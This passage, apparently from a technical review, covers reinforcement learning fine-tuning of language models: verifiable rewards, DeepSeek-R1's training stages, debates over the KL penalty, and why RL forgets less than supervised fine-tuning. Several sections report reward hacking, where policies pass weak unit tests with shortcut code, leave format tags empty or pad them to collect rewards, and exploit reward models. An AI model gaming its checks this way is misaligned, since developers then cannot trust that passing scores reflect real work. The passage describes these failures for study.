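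Preventing entropy collapse may help preserve general capabilities, because varied answers are useful beyond the trained task. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models with more severe collapse were worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy less well. Entropy also fell on prompts from outside the training domain, though more slowly than on prompts within it. These are correlations, so restoring entropy might not restore calibration.

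The benchmarks used to evaluate these methods can't show whether they preserve general capabilities. *DAPO* reports results only for mathematics, and Zheng and colleagues and Khatri and colleagues only for mathematics and programming. The closest evidence comes from Khatri and colleagues' small-batch runs, in which the pass rate on held-out problems from the training set kept rising after scores on separate benchmarks had stopped improving. Larger batches avoided this.

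## Rewards that can be checked, and whether the drift penalty is still needed

Clipping and the other limits on single updates keep a run from failing, but they can't correct a faulty reward. In the earlier example with three answers, the policy needed a KL penalty because the reward model preferred a broken string, C, to the good answer, B. A program that checks answers would give C a reward of 0. Lowering the penalty weight β, however far, would then only move probability toward B.

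Checkable rewards therefore remove the penalty's original purpose, at least where the checker is right. Some developers still use the penalty and others have dropped it, and both groups report experiments that support their choice.

### The same objective with a different scorer

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The method keeps the penalized RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function, which returns a positive reward if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The Tülu team ran this stage with PPO after the model had learned from human preferences. They used it for mathematics and for instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. Earlier researchers had trained on checked answers only to improve mathematics,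 whereas the Tülu team did so as one stage in training a general assistant. They report that performance improved on targeted benchmarks such as GSM8K and was maintained on other tasks. Because the objective still included the drift penalty, this result doesn't show whether the checker or the penalty protected those other tasks.

### How a checker can still be wrong

A checker that compares a final number with the correct one gives a correct answer the maximum reward, so nonsense can't score higher, the way it can with a reward model. But a checker can still accept a bad answer.

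Weak tests are one cause. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and every test list is in ascending order. A function that returns the last element passes every test, so RL reinforces it as strongly as a correct solution. The KL penalty would hardly help, because the shortcut is ordinary code that the reference model might well have written.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek built tests for 7,655 contest problems whose official tests were not public. A language model wrote programs that generate test inputs, including very large ones that make slow code exceed the time limit. The team discarded any test that known correct solutions failed, then selected tests that known incorrect solutions failed. These tests catch the mistakes that human contestants made, but a policy may make other mistakes that they miss.

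Lucky guesses are a less serious problem than weak tests, which reward the same shortcut every time. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each, so a random choice earns the reward between 12.5 and 25 percent of the time. This adds noise but doesn't consistently favor any one line of bad reasoning. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to check a written proof automatically.

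Policies can also exploit rewards for format. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model, Qwen2-VL, to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how far apart two objects are. In one version, the model had to write a description of the video between a pair of tags before answering. It sometimes left the tags empty and still received the format reward. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model sometimes wrote extra pairs of empty tags.

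These failures are still easier to manage than those of a reward model. Guo and colleagues avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale RL. They trained one model on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps. For a later model, they used reward models for general conversation, but only in the last 400 steps, because they found that training on reward model scores for longer could lead to exploitation.

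### R1-Zero: large gains and mixed languages

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning because Guo and colleagues suspected that human solutions, which often leave out the steps where people reconsider or check their work, would limit the strategies the model tried. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning inside the required tags.

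At each training step, GRPO compared 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and to 86.7 percent when the model wrote several solutions and gave the most common answer. As the solutions grew longer, the model more often reconsidered earlier steps in its reasoning. Some of the late improvement came from doubling the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, which DeepSeek did at training step 8,200. Both the scores and the answer lengths jumped at that point.

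DeepSeek kept the KL penalty, with β = 0.001, but replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Guo and colleagues explain that a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances stability against room to explore. After the first replacement, the objective no longer measured distance from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the penalty slowed the drift without limiting how far the policy could eventually go.

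R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a solution. The pretraining data was mostly in those two languages, and neither part of the reward depended on which one the model used. The drift penalty could do little to prevent the mixing because its reference model was refreshed from the policy, so once the policy mixed languages, the next reference did too. R1-Zero was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its RL training had not covered.

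### The stages that made R1 readable

DeepSeek then built a second model, R1, by first training the same base model to imitate a few thousand readable solutions. To produce these, DeepSeek generated solutions with R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

The next stage was RL on reasoning tasks, with an added reward equal to the share of words in the target language. For an English question, a solution with 900 English words out of 1,000 would earn 0.9. Guo and colleagues found that this reward slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because it made the reasoning more readable. They also set the clipping parameter ε to 10, compared with the common 0.2. A token's probability could rise to 11 times its earlier value before clipping stopped the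 token from contributing to the update, and there was effectively no limit on how far it could fall.

The third stage was another round of imitation, on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were correct reasoning solutions sampled from the model produced by the RL stage. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek took some of these from the data it had used to fine-tune its earlier assistant, DeepSeek-V3, which amounts to replaying old fine-tuning data. A final RL stage of 1,700 steps combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with the 400 steps of reward-model training for helpfulness and harmlessness.

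The table shows scores for R1-Zero and for R1 after each stage.

| Test | R1-Zero | First imitation | Reasoning RL | Second imitation | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
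| C-Eval, Chinese exam questions | 92.8 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard, quality of chat answers | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The reasoning RL stage did little visible harm. Scores improved on 18 of the 20 benchmarks that Guo and colleagues report, including factual questions and Chinese exams. Some of this improvement is probably recovery, because the model had just imitated a small, narrow dataset and scored well below R1-Zero on both kinds of test. The second round of imitation lowered both scores again, and the final RL stage restored them. Comparing stages doesn't show what the model lost relative to DeepSeek-V3-Base, and there was no parallel run without the KL penalty.

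Making the model readable may have made it worse at some tasks. R1 is much better than R1-Zero at following instructions, but it scores four points lower on GPQA and nine points lower on the Chinese olympiad. The large final gain on ArenaHard also calls for some caution, because DeepSeek had trained its helpfulness reward model on judgments collected from DeepSeek-V3 with ArenaHard's prompt format. The reward was therefore probably close to what the benchmark measures.

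### Conflicting results on the penalty

Some teams concluded that the penalty hinders training. *DAPO* and *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) both dropped it. He and colleagues started from smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning, and trained them in stages with increasing limits on answer length. With β = 0.001, the penalty pulled the policy back toward the reference in the second stage, and the score on a mathematics test stalled. Their full recipe, which omitted the penalty, raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average on two years of AIME and a programming benchmark from 57.8 to 72.8 percent.

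In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that the same β made almost no difference. They mainly studied whether a weaker model can follow a stronger one's reasoning, and tested the penalty as a possible way to achieve this. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics and measured pass@4 (the share of problems for which at least one of four sampled answers is correct) and how improbable the trained model's reasoning was under the starting model.

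| Training | Pass@4, percent | Surprise, nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, best checkpoint | 55.6 | 0.129 |
| No penalty, step 120 | 53.1 | 0.114 |
| β = 0.001 | 55.2 | 0.131 |
| β = 0.1 | 50.2 | 0.114 |

At β = 0.001, the penalty affected neither the score nor the surprise. At β = 0.1, it made the reasoning more predictable but lowered pass@4 by more than five points. An earlier checkpoint of the run without a penalty produced equally predictable reasoning and scored three points higher than the β = 0.1 run. Gao, Schulman and Hilton similarly found that a penalty gave no more true reward than early stopping at the same KL. The differences here are uncertain because most of the scores have a standard error of about two points.

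Liao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Their training on video questions easily collapsed without a penalty, and β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. Their evidence is a pair of curves showing the reward for correct format, which only the versions with tags received. Their best model answered directly and had no format reward, so the curves don't show whether it needed the penalty. That model, with two billion parameters and the same β, improved from 23.3 to 35.4 percent on a benchmark of spatial questions.

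ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA method for very long RL runs, keeps the drift penalty but periodically resets the reference to a more recent policy, an approach similar to DeepSeek's.

### Why the same β can have such different effects

The effect of a given β depends on the length of the answers. If training shifts the policy by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the total shift over a 50-token answer is 0.5 nats. On AIME, He and colleagues' starting models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per answer, so the total shift would be about 100 nats. The table shows the resulting penalties, which can be compared with the reward of 1 for a correct answer.

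| β | 10,000 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |

GRPO averages over tokens, but this doesn't change the balance between the reward term and the penalty, because it divides both by the same length. With long answers and β = 0.1, the policy can make only tiny changes per token, which may explain the loss that Jiao and colleagues measured. They also cite token-level studies that attribute part of the gain from RLVR to the positions where the policy differs most from its starting model. A strong penalty would suppress some of those changes.

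By this calculation, the penalty in the video experiment should have been far too weak to matter. Liao and colleagues suggest that spatial questions may be a special case. Another possible explanation is that the penalty lets the policy recover after it stops following the format. When all the policy's answers fail, GRPO's reward term is zero, so only the penalty remains in the update, and it pulls the policy back toward a model that still wrote usable answers. Common optimizers rescale small gradients, so even a weak pull could be enough.

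The same mechanism can hold back a run that is training well. He and colleagues point out that groups of answers with identical rewards add nothing to the reward term but still add to the penalty. Once every answer is correct on three-quarters of the prompts, the penalty has about four times its original weight relative to the reward. They removed such groups from their batches, so this can't fully explain why their run stalled.

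The age of the reference probably matters more there, because the policy had already improved by the second stage, and a penalty for drifting from an old reference works against that improvement. DeepSeek and ProRL avoid this by updating the reference, but the penalty then no longer protects abilities that only the original model had.

The runs also differed in their starting models and other safeguards. He and colleagues started from models that already wrote long, coherent solutions, and their safeguards included keeping entropy above a target and training only on freshly generated answers. Qwen2-VL did worse on spatial questions when asked to reason before answering, so its training with tags started from a behaviour it was poor at. The penalty may matter most when the starting model is fragile and there are few other safeguards, but none of these teams varied the starting model and the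 safeguards separately.

Nearly all this evidence concerns the skill being trained. Jiao and colleagues tested only mathematics, and He and colleagues report mathematics and programming. Liao and colleagues left two kinds of spatial question out of training. Their two-billion-parameter model improved from 24.7 to 26.8 percent on route planning and stayed at 18.9 percent on questions about the order in which objects appear. Both are closely related to the trained task, so the finding that training works better without a penalty does not rule out serious forgetting of other skills.

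### Restricting the penalty to correct answers

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests forgetting more directly. A team from the Chinese company Meituan and Nanyang Technological University trained three sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics, then on general chat with a reward model, and measured how much of the mathematical ability remained.

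They also proposed a new penalty, called CoKL. It rests on the fact that the KL divergence from the reference to the policy splits into three parts:

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = KL(correctness) + Z · KL(π_ref⁺ ‖ π⁺) + (1 − Z) · KL(π_ref⁻ ‖ π⁻)

Here Z is the reference model's probability of answering correctly. π⁺ is the policy's distribution over correct answers only, rescaled to sum to one, and π⁻ is the same for incorrect answers. The first part penalizes any change in the total probability of being correct, even an increase. The last part penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of incorrect answers, which don't need to be preserved. CoKL keeps only KL(π_ref⁺ ‖ π⁺).

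Suppose a reference model solves a problem by method A with probability 0.15 and by method B with probability 0.05, and is wrong the rest of the time. If a trained policy uses A 73.5 percent of the time and B 24.5 percent, it keeps the reference model's three-to-one ratio of A to B. Its CoKL penalty is therefore zero, while the full divergence is 2.6 nats, mostly because the policy gives far fewer wrong answers. A policy that uses A 97 percent of the time and B only 1 percent is equally accurate, but its CoKL penalty is 0.59 nats because it rarely uses B.

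In the results below, 100 for mathematics is the model's score before chat training, and 0 is the score of the run without a penalty. For chat, 0 is the score before chat training, and 100 is the score of the run without a penalty.

| Method during chat training | Mathematics: 0.6B / 1.7B / 4B | Chat: 0.6B / 1.7B / 4B |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| KL(π ‖ π_ref), the usual order | 68 / 26 / −340 | 85 / 102 / 78 |
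| KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 71 / 73 / 45 | 93 / 98 / 102 |
| Imitating the reference's correct answers | 74 / 73 / 43 | 95 / 98 / 104 |
| CoKL | 72 / 75 / 46 | 101 / 101 / 104 |

The usual penalty was unreliable. With the largest model, it led to a loss in mathematics 4.4 times as large as with no penalty, though that could still be only a few points if the unpenalized run lost little. Reversing the order of the divergence worked much better. CoKL's advantage over this reversed penalty was mostly small, and clearest for chat with the smallest model.

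Part of the mathematical argument for CoKL also matters little in practice. The team proves that the usual penalty always keeps the policy below perfect accuracy, because it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by at most exp(1/β). For a model that starts at 20 percent accuracy, the ceiling is 40 percent at β = 1 but 99.98 percent at β = 0.1. The proof also assumes that the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts, but in the experiment the reward came from chat prompts and CoKL used a separate set.

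That separate set seems to explain most of the retention. Before chat training, the team had the reference model answer a set of prompts, apparently mathematics problems, and stored the answers that a program verified as correct. One part of CoKL's update makes these stored answers more probable, while the other makes the policy's own correct answers less probable, and the two cancel when the distributions match. When the team removed the first part from the 1.7-billion-parameter run, the mathematics score fell from 75 to 4. When it removed the second part instead, the mathematics score was 73 and the chat score fell from 101 to 98.

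CoKL therefore works largely as replay of the model's own earlier answers, like the self-generated text that Marek and colleagues used. It needs prompts for each skill developers want to keep, a way to check the answers, and a starting model that answers some of the prompts correctly.

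## Why learning from the model's own answers disturbs less

In 2025, several groups reported that RL forgets much less than supervised fine-tuning on the same task, even without replay or a KL penalty. Most attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers the model itself generates during training. In supervised fine-tuning, the answers usually come from people or from another model.

Earlier comparisons of the two methods mostly measured how well a new skill carries over to other problems. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) changed the inputs of a task but kept its rules. Imitating correct expert solutions lowered performance on the changed inputs, while RL from the same checkpoint raised it. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) likewise found that RL transfers better to related tasks. Neither result establishes what happens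 to unrelated skills.

### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. Their RL runs used GRPO with 64 answers per prompt, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and no KL penalty. The supervised runs used the same prompts, with solutions generated by other models (DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry) and filtered for correctness. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, common misconceptions, instruction following and programming.

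A higher learning rate usually brings both more learning and more forgetting, so comparing one run of each method would be misleading. Instead, the team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old tasks hardly changed with RL but fell with supervised fine-tuning. In mathematics, even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a large loss on the old tasks. The team found the same pattern when they trained a robot-control model with seven billion parameters to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

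Larger supervised models, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, started with better general scores but lost them in the same way. This is evidence against Bai and colleagues' view that size is the main protection. Supervised training also changed more than the format of the answers. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, a measure of similarity between the trained model's internal representations and the starting model's was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after supervised training. The steep loss in mathematics may be partly due to the choice of teacher, since DeepSeek-R1's long solutions probably look very different from anything Qwen would write.

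To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of finished runs, so they built a toy version of the problem. They trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. For digits, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so 0 and 8 were both acceptable labels for a 4. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

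The point of the parity rule is that many different policies solve the task equally well. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the starting network gives each even label a probability of 0.16 and each odd label 0.04. It is then right 80 percent of the time. Here are two trained networks that are both right 99 percent of the time:

| | Label 0 | Each other even label | Each odd label | KL(π_0 ‖ π) |
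|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network π_0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Probability spread over even labels | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.002 | 0.43 |
| Nearly everything on label 0 | 0.982 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 3.11 |

One of the supervised datasets labeled every even digit as 0, so training on it teaches the policy in the last row. The RL reward doesn't favor the label 0.

In the toy task, a single curve predicted forgetting from KL(π_0 ‖ π), measured on the new task, across both the RL and supervised runs. Its R² was 0.96, meaning that it accounted for 96 percent of the variation. The opposite order, KL(π ‖ π_0), reached 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58, and changes in the network's internal activations about 0.5. In the language models, the relationship between KL(π_0 ‖ π) and forgetting was weaker but still strong, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues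 attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

They also tested the idea by changing the labels used for supervised training. In the toy task, they could calculate the labels that solve the task with the least possible drift. These labels scale up the starting network's probabilities for the correct answers in proportion, as in the second row of the table. Supervised training on these "oracle" labels caused even less forgetting than RL. Supervised training on labels from a network already trained with RL matched RL's trade-off between learning the task and forgetting. In this setting, then, the algorithm affects forgetting only through the distribution the model ends up with. Nobody can calculate the oracle labels for a language model, so the oracle test was possible only in the toy task.

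### Why RL tends to find a nearby solution

A short calculation explains how much drift a task requires. Let P_0 be the probability that the starting model answers a prompt correctly, and let π_0⁺ be its distribution over correct answers alone, as in CoKL. For any policy that is always correct,

KL(π ‖ π_0) = KL(π ‖ π_0⁺) − log P_0

The first term is zero only if the policy keeps the starting model's proportions among correct answers, so the smallest possible drift is −log P_0. This minimum is lower for a stronger starting model. It is 4.6 nats if the starting model was right 1 percent of the time, 1.6 nats at 20 percent and 0.22 nats at 80 percent.

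Sampling answers from the model and discarding the wrong ones produces exactly π_0⁺. Shenfeld and colleagues describe policy-gradient training as repeatedly filtering the current policy's answers in this way and fitting the policy to those that remain. They prove that this process converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π_0).

The theorem assumes a finite set of possible answers and a reward of 0 or 1. The available policies must form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class of distributions, and include one that solves the task. Each fit must be exact, or the errors must add up to a finite total. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form such a family.

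An ordinary policy-gradient step also fits the target distribution only crudely. If two correct answers have probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05, they have the same advantage, but the update moves the first answer's logit three times as far. The ratio between them then grows instead of staying at three to one, much as in entropy collapse. The theorem also concerns KL(π ‖ π_0), while the best predictor of forgetting was KL(π_0 ‖ π). It is therefore best read as describing the direction of RL's bias, and experiments have to show how strong that bias is in a real model.

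### On-policy data or learning from mistakes?

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, RL trains on the model's own answers and makes wrong answers less likely. Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, also found that RL forgets less, but they attributed this to RL's weighting of answers by their advantages, which they think restrains the updates. Shenfeld and colleagues interpreted this as a claim about learning from wrong answers and tested it on the chemistry task with four training objectives.

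| Objective | Source of answers | Uses wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model itself | Yes | Low |
| REINFORCE with weights of 1 and 0 | The model itself | No | Low |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Another model | No | High |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | High |

SimPO trains a model to prefer a given correct answer to a given wrong one. REINFORCE with a weight of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones in effect trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, sampled afresh at each step. This version of REINFORCE behaved like GRPO, while SimPO behaved like supervised fine-tuning, so the source of the answers seems to matter more than whether training uses mistakes. However, this comparison covers only one task and one three-billion-parameter model.

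In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) studied the question more broadly. They trained Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters on three tasks: following instructions that a program can check (IFEval), multiple-choice general knowledge (MMLU), and Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. After training a model on one task, they tested it on the other two, as well as on competition mathematics and two safety datasets. The supervised data were correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell below gives the gain on the trained task, then the average drop on the other tests, in percentage points; a negative drop is an improvement.

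| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
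| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

The supervised models trained on MMLU and Countdown lost between 15 and 39 points on other tasks, while the RL models lost almost nothing. Lowering the learning rate made the supervised models forget less, but they then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes over the data.

Chen and colleagues included a version of REINFORCE with no advantage estimate to answer Lai and colleagues. It learned less than GRPO but forgot about as little on two of the three tasks. It did worse on instruction following, where Llama lost 7.7 points, compared with 3.4 under GRPO, and Qwen lost 2.9 points for a gain of only 5.7. Chen and colleagues treat these as similarly low levels of forgetting, which seems a little generous. The advantage estimate may well help on instruction following, though both RL methods still forgot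 less than supervised training.

They also repeated the GRPO runs without the KL penalty, to see whether the penalty was responsible for the smaller disturbance. Gains and drops were similar with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0), except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. This exception is consistent with the penalty's mixed results in training with checkable rewards.

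Some of the abilities that a model appears to lose in supervised training are probably still there, and only its habits have changed. Judges preferred the original Llama-3.1-8B's answers to GPT-4's on 41.6 percent of a set of ordinary chat prompts. The figure was 42.0 percent after RL on Countdown and zero after supervised training on Countdown. A model that had only lost some knowledge would still win sometimes, so this one seems to have started treating every prompt as something like an arithmetic puzzle. Earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite found that a carefully chosen prompt can sometimes recover abilities that a model appears to have forgotten.

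### One peak or two

These results contradict textbook reasoning, which predicts that RL should lose more old behaviour than supervised fine-tuning. Let π* be the optimal policy for the new task. Supervised fine-tuning on samples from π* minimizes KL(π* ‖ π), which becomes very large if π gives very low probability to answers that π* produces. RL with a KL penalty minimizes KL(π ‖ π*), which allows π to concentrate on one part of π* and leave out the rest.

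Chen and colleagues use "forward KL" to mean KL(π* ‖ π), which measures the distance from the optimal policy, but Shenfeld and colleagues use it to mean KL(π_0 ‖ π), which measures the distance from the starting policy. A result about one therefore does not carry over to the other.

To resolve the puzzle, Chen and colleagues simulated policies as bell curves on a line. The target had a large peak for old behaviour and a smaller one for new behaviour. Their first policy was a single bell curve sitting on the old peak, so it could learn the new behaviour only by moving away from that peak. In this case the textbook prediction held. By the time the policy's overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 under the supervised objective and 0.70 under the RL objective.

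They then gave the policy two bell curves, one near the old peak and one three units away from the new peak. RL moved the second curve to the new peak and left the first almost where it was. The supervised objective also took probability away from the old peak, where the overlap fell by 0.12. A large language model can already do many things, so the policy with two curves is arguably the better analogy. When they increased the distance to the new peak to between four and six units, RL also began to cause forgetting.

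### Why fresh answers matter

A model can still forget a lot when trained on its own answers if they are sampled only once, before training begins. Chen and colleagues tested this with a method they call Self-SFT, which keeps the correct answers and uses them for ordinary supervised training. Training Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU this way lowered its average on the other tasks by 34.6 points, compared with 0.3 for GRPO.

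Self-SFT moved the model about ten times as far in KL as GRPO did, which doesn't fit well with the theory behind RL's Razor. The starting model's correct answers are samples from π_0⁺, the closest distribution that solves the task, so imitating them, as Self-SFT does, should cause very little drift.

The likely reason is that the training set contains only a few samples from that distribution, in this case at most five per prompt. Imitation keeps raising the probability of these stored answers until the model reproduces them word for word. When the model instead learns from answers it samples during training, they all earn the same reward once it has learned the task and is always correct, so the updates cancel on average.

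Sampling new answers at the start of each epoch (one pass over the prompts) gives most of this benefit. The model has little time to memorize one set of answers before the next replaces it, and each new set comes from the updated model. With two Qwen models on instruction following and MMLU, this method matched or beat the accuracy of supervised training on the larger model's answers, with mild forgetting or none. Supervised training on answers saved from an RL run also worked fairly well, though the models learned slightly less than with RL and forgot slightly more. Both methods take less compute than generating answers at every step.

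The same experiments weaken the claim that KL predicts forgetting. Across all models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL(π_0 ‖ π) and the drop on other tasks, which in a straight-line fit would explain only about 27 percent of the variation. GRPO on Countdown moved Llama-3.2-1B by 70.6 nats with no loss on other tasks, while Self-SFT on MMLU moved it by 39.3 nats and severely damaged performance on other tasks. This may be partly because KL adds up over tokens, which makes tasks with different answer lengths hard to compare. But KL sometimes ranks runs wrongly within a single task too. On MMLU, training on the larger model's answers moved Llama-3.2-1B further than training on its own answers did, but caused less forgetting. In these experiments, KL on the new task separates RL from supervised training well but is much less reliable for ranking two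 supervised runs.

### Looking inside the network

A simpler explanation would be that RL changes only a few weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee et al., 2025) reported that RL leaves most weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning changes nearly all of them.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the untouched weights to rounding. Many developers train in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Near a weight of 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a common optimizer changes a weight by roughly 0.000001 per step, so the result rounds back to the old value. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in the more precise float32 format, the models performed identically, but RL made small changes to all the weights. In the toy task, the size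 of the weight changes also predicted forgetting poorly, so counting changed weights would probably explain little about forgetting even without the rounding problem.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked at which parts of the network still do the same job after training. They studied attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they found a "circuit" of 297 heads, about half of the total, responsible for answering chemistry questions. The model's new circuit included 52 percent of the original heads after supervised fine-tuning and 68 percent after RL.

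The gap is real but less dramatic than it sounds, because each circuit covers about half the network and any two would overlap a good deal by chance. A random set of heads would include 46 percent of the heads in the original model's circuit if it were as large as the supervised model's circuit, and 51 percent if it were as large as the RL model's. The study also covers only one model, and the team started RL from the supervised model instead of the original, so RL may have restored some heads that supervised training had displaced. Jin and colleagues (2025) reported a similar recovery in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, and DeepSeek-R1's scores on factual questions also rose again when RL followed imitation.

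Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that the RL model had moved further from the starting model in KL than the supervised model, even though it forgot less. They measured KL on the retention benchmarks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task, so their finding does not directly refute the earlier result. But it suggests that a model's output probabilities can change considerably without the model losing the underlying abilities.

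### What imitation teaches by accident

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned the two-peak simulation into theorems. In the simplest case, old and new behaviour never overlap, and the policy devotes a share s of its probability to old behaviour. The loss for supervised training on new data alone is then

−log(1 − s) + KL(p_new ‖ π_new)

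where p_new is the new data and π_new is the part of the policy devoted to it. At s = 0.75 the first term is 1.39, at s = 0.5 it is 0.69, and at s = 0 it disappears. The best policy therefore gives up the old behaviour entirely, even if it already performs both perfectly. If a fraction λ of the training data is old, the best share becomes λ, which is a compact explanation of why replay works for supervised training.

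For RL, the corresponding term is lowest when s equals the share of old behaviour in the target. Training also barely disturbs the old behaviour, provided the old and new behaviours are well separated. But the RL target in this theory already includes the old behaviour, while the supervised target does not, so a good part of the conclusion is built into the setup. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* that the comparison depends on the targets as well as on the two objectives. The theory also leaves out prompts. A real prompt usually shows which task is meant, so algebra training need not take probability away from French. However, Llama's fall to zero on chat prompts after training on Countdown does look like the kind of collapse the theory describes.

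Liang and colleagues asked how imitating correct answers could cause wrong answers on an old task. Their explanation is that a teacher's answers have a style as well as a meaning, and the model learns both. Suppose the right answer to an old prompt is affirmative. The model gives "yes" and "yep" a score of 1.0 each and "no" and "nope" a score of 0.6 each, and it outputs the word with the highest score. It is then trained on a new task to imitate a teacher who is always right but always says "nope" instead of "no". Learning this preference might raise the score of "nope" on the old prompt by 0.5 and lower that of "no" by 0.5. The average score of the negative answers is still 0.6, but "nope" now scores 1.1, so the model answers the old prompt incorrectly.

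RL rewards "no" and "nope" equally, so the reward doesn't teach the model to prefer either word. Liang and colleagues study a single-layer model that outputs one word. In this model, RL and supervised training move the scores for meaning in the same direction. If the model starts with no preference among equivalent words, RL with exact gradients never creates one, and the model keeps perfect accuracy on the old task. Supervised training causes errors on the old task under specific conditions, including a shift in the typical prompt and a stronger preference in one class of answers than in the other. These errors return to zero if supervised training on the new task continues long enough with small steps.

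The mechanism is plausible for larger models, since Qwen would learn a great deal of style along with the mathematics from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. But RL in practice relies on random samples, which can create preferences that the reward doesn't specify. R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese may be one example.

### "RL Forgets!"

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the earlier tests were too easy. Lai and colleagues, for instance, trained a vision-language model on datasets published two to seven years before the model, so it may have seen much of the material in pretraining. Luo and colleagues built a benchmark called MRCL from five datasets released between May and October 2025, covering medical questions, navigation, geometry and other mathematics, visual puzzles, and financial charts. They chose tasks on which the starting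 model did poorly and trained it on all five datasets in sequence.

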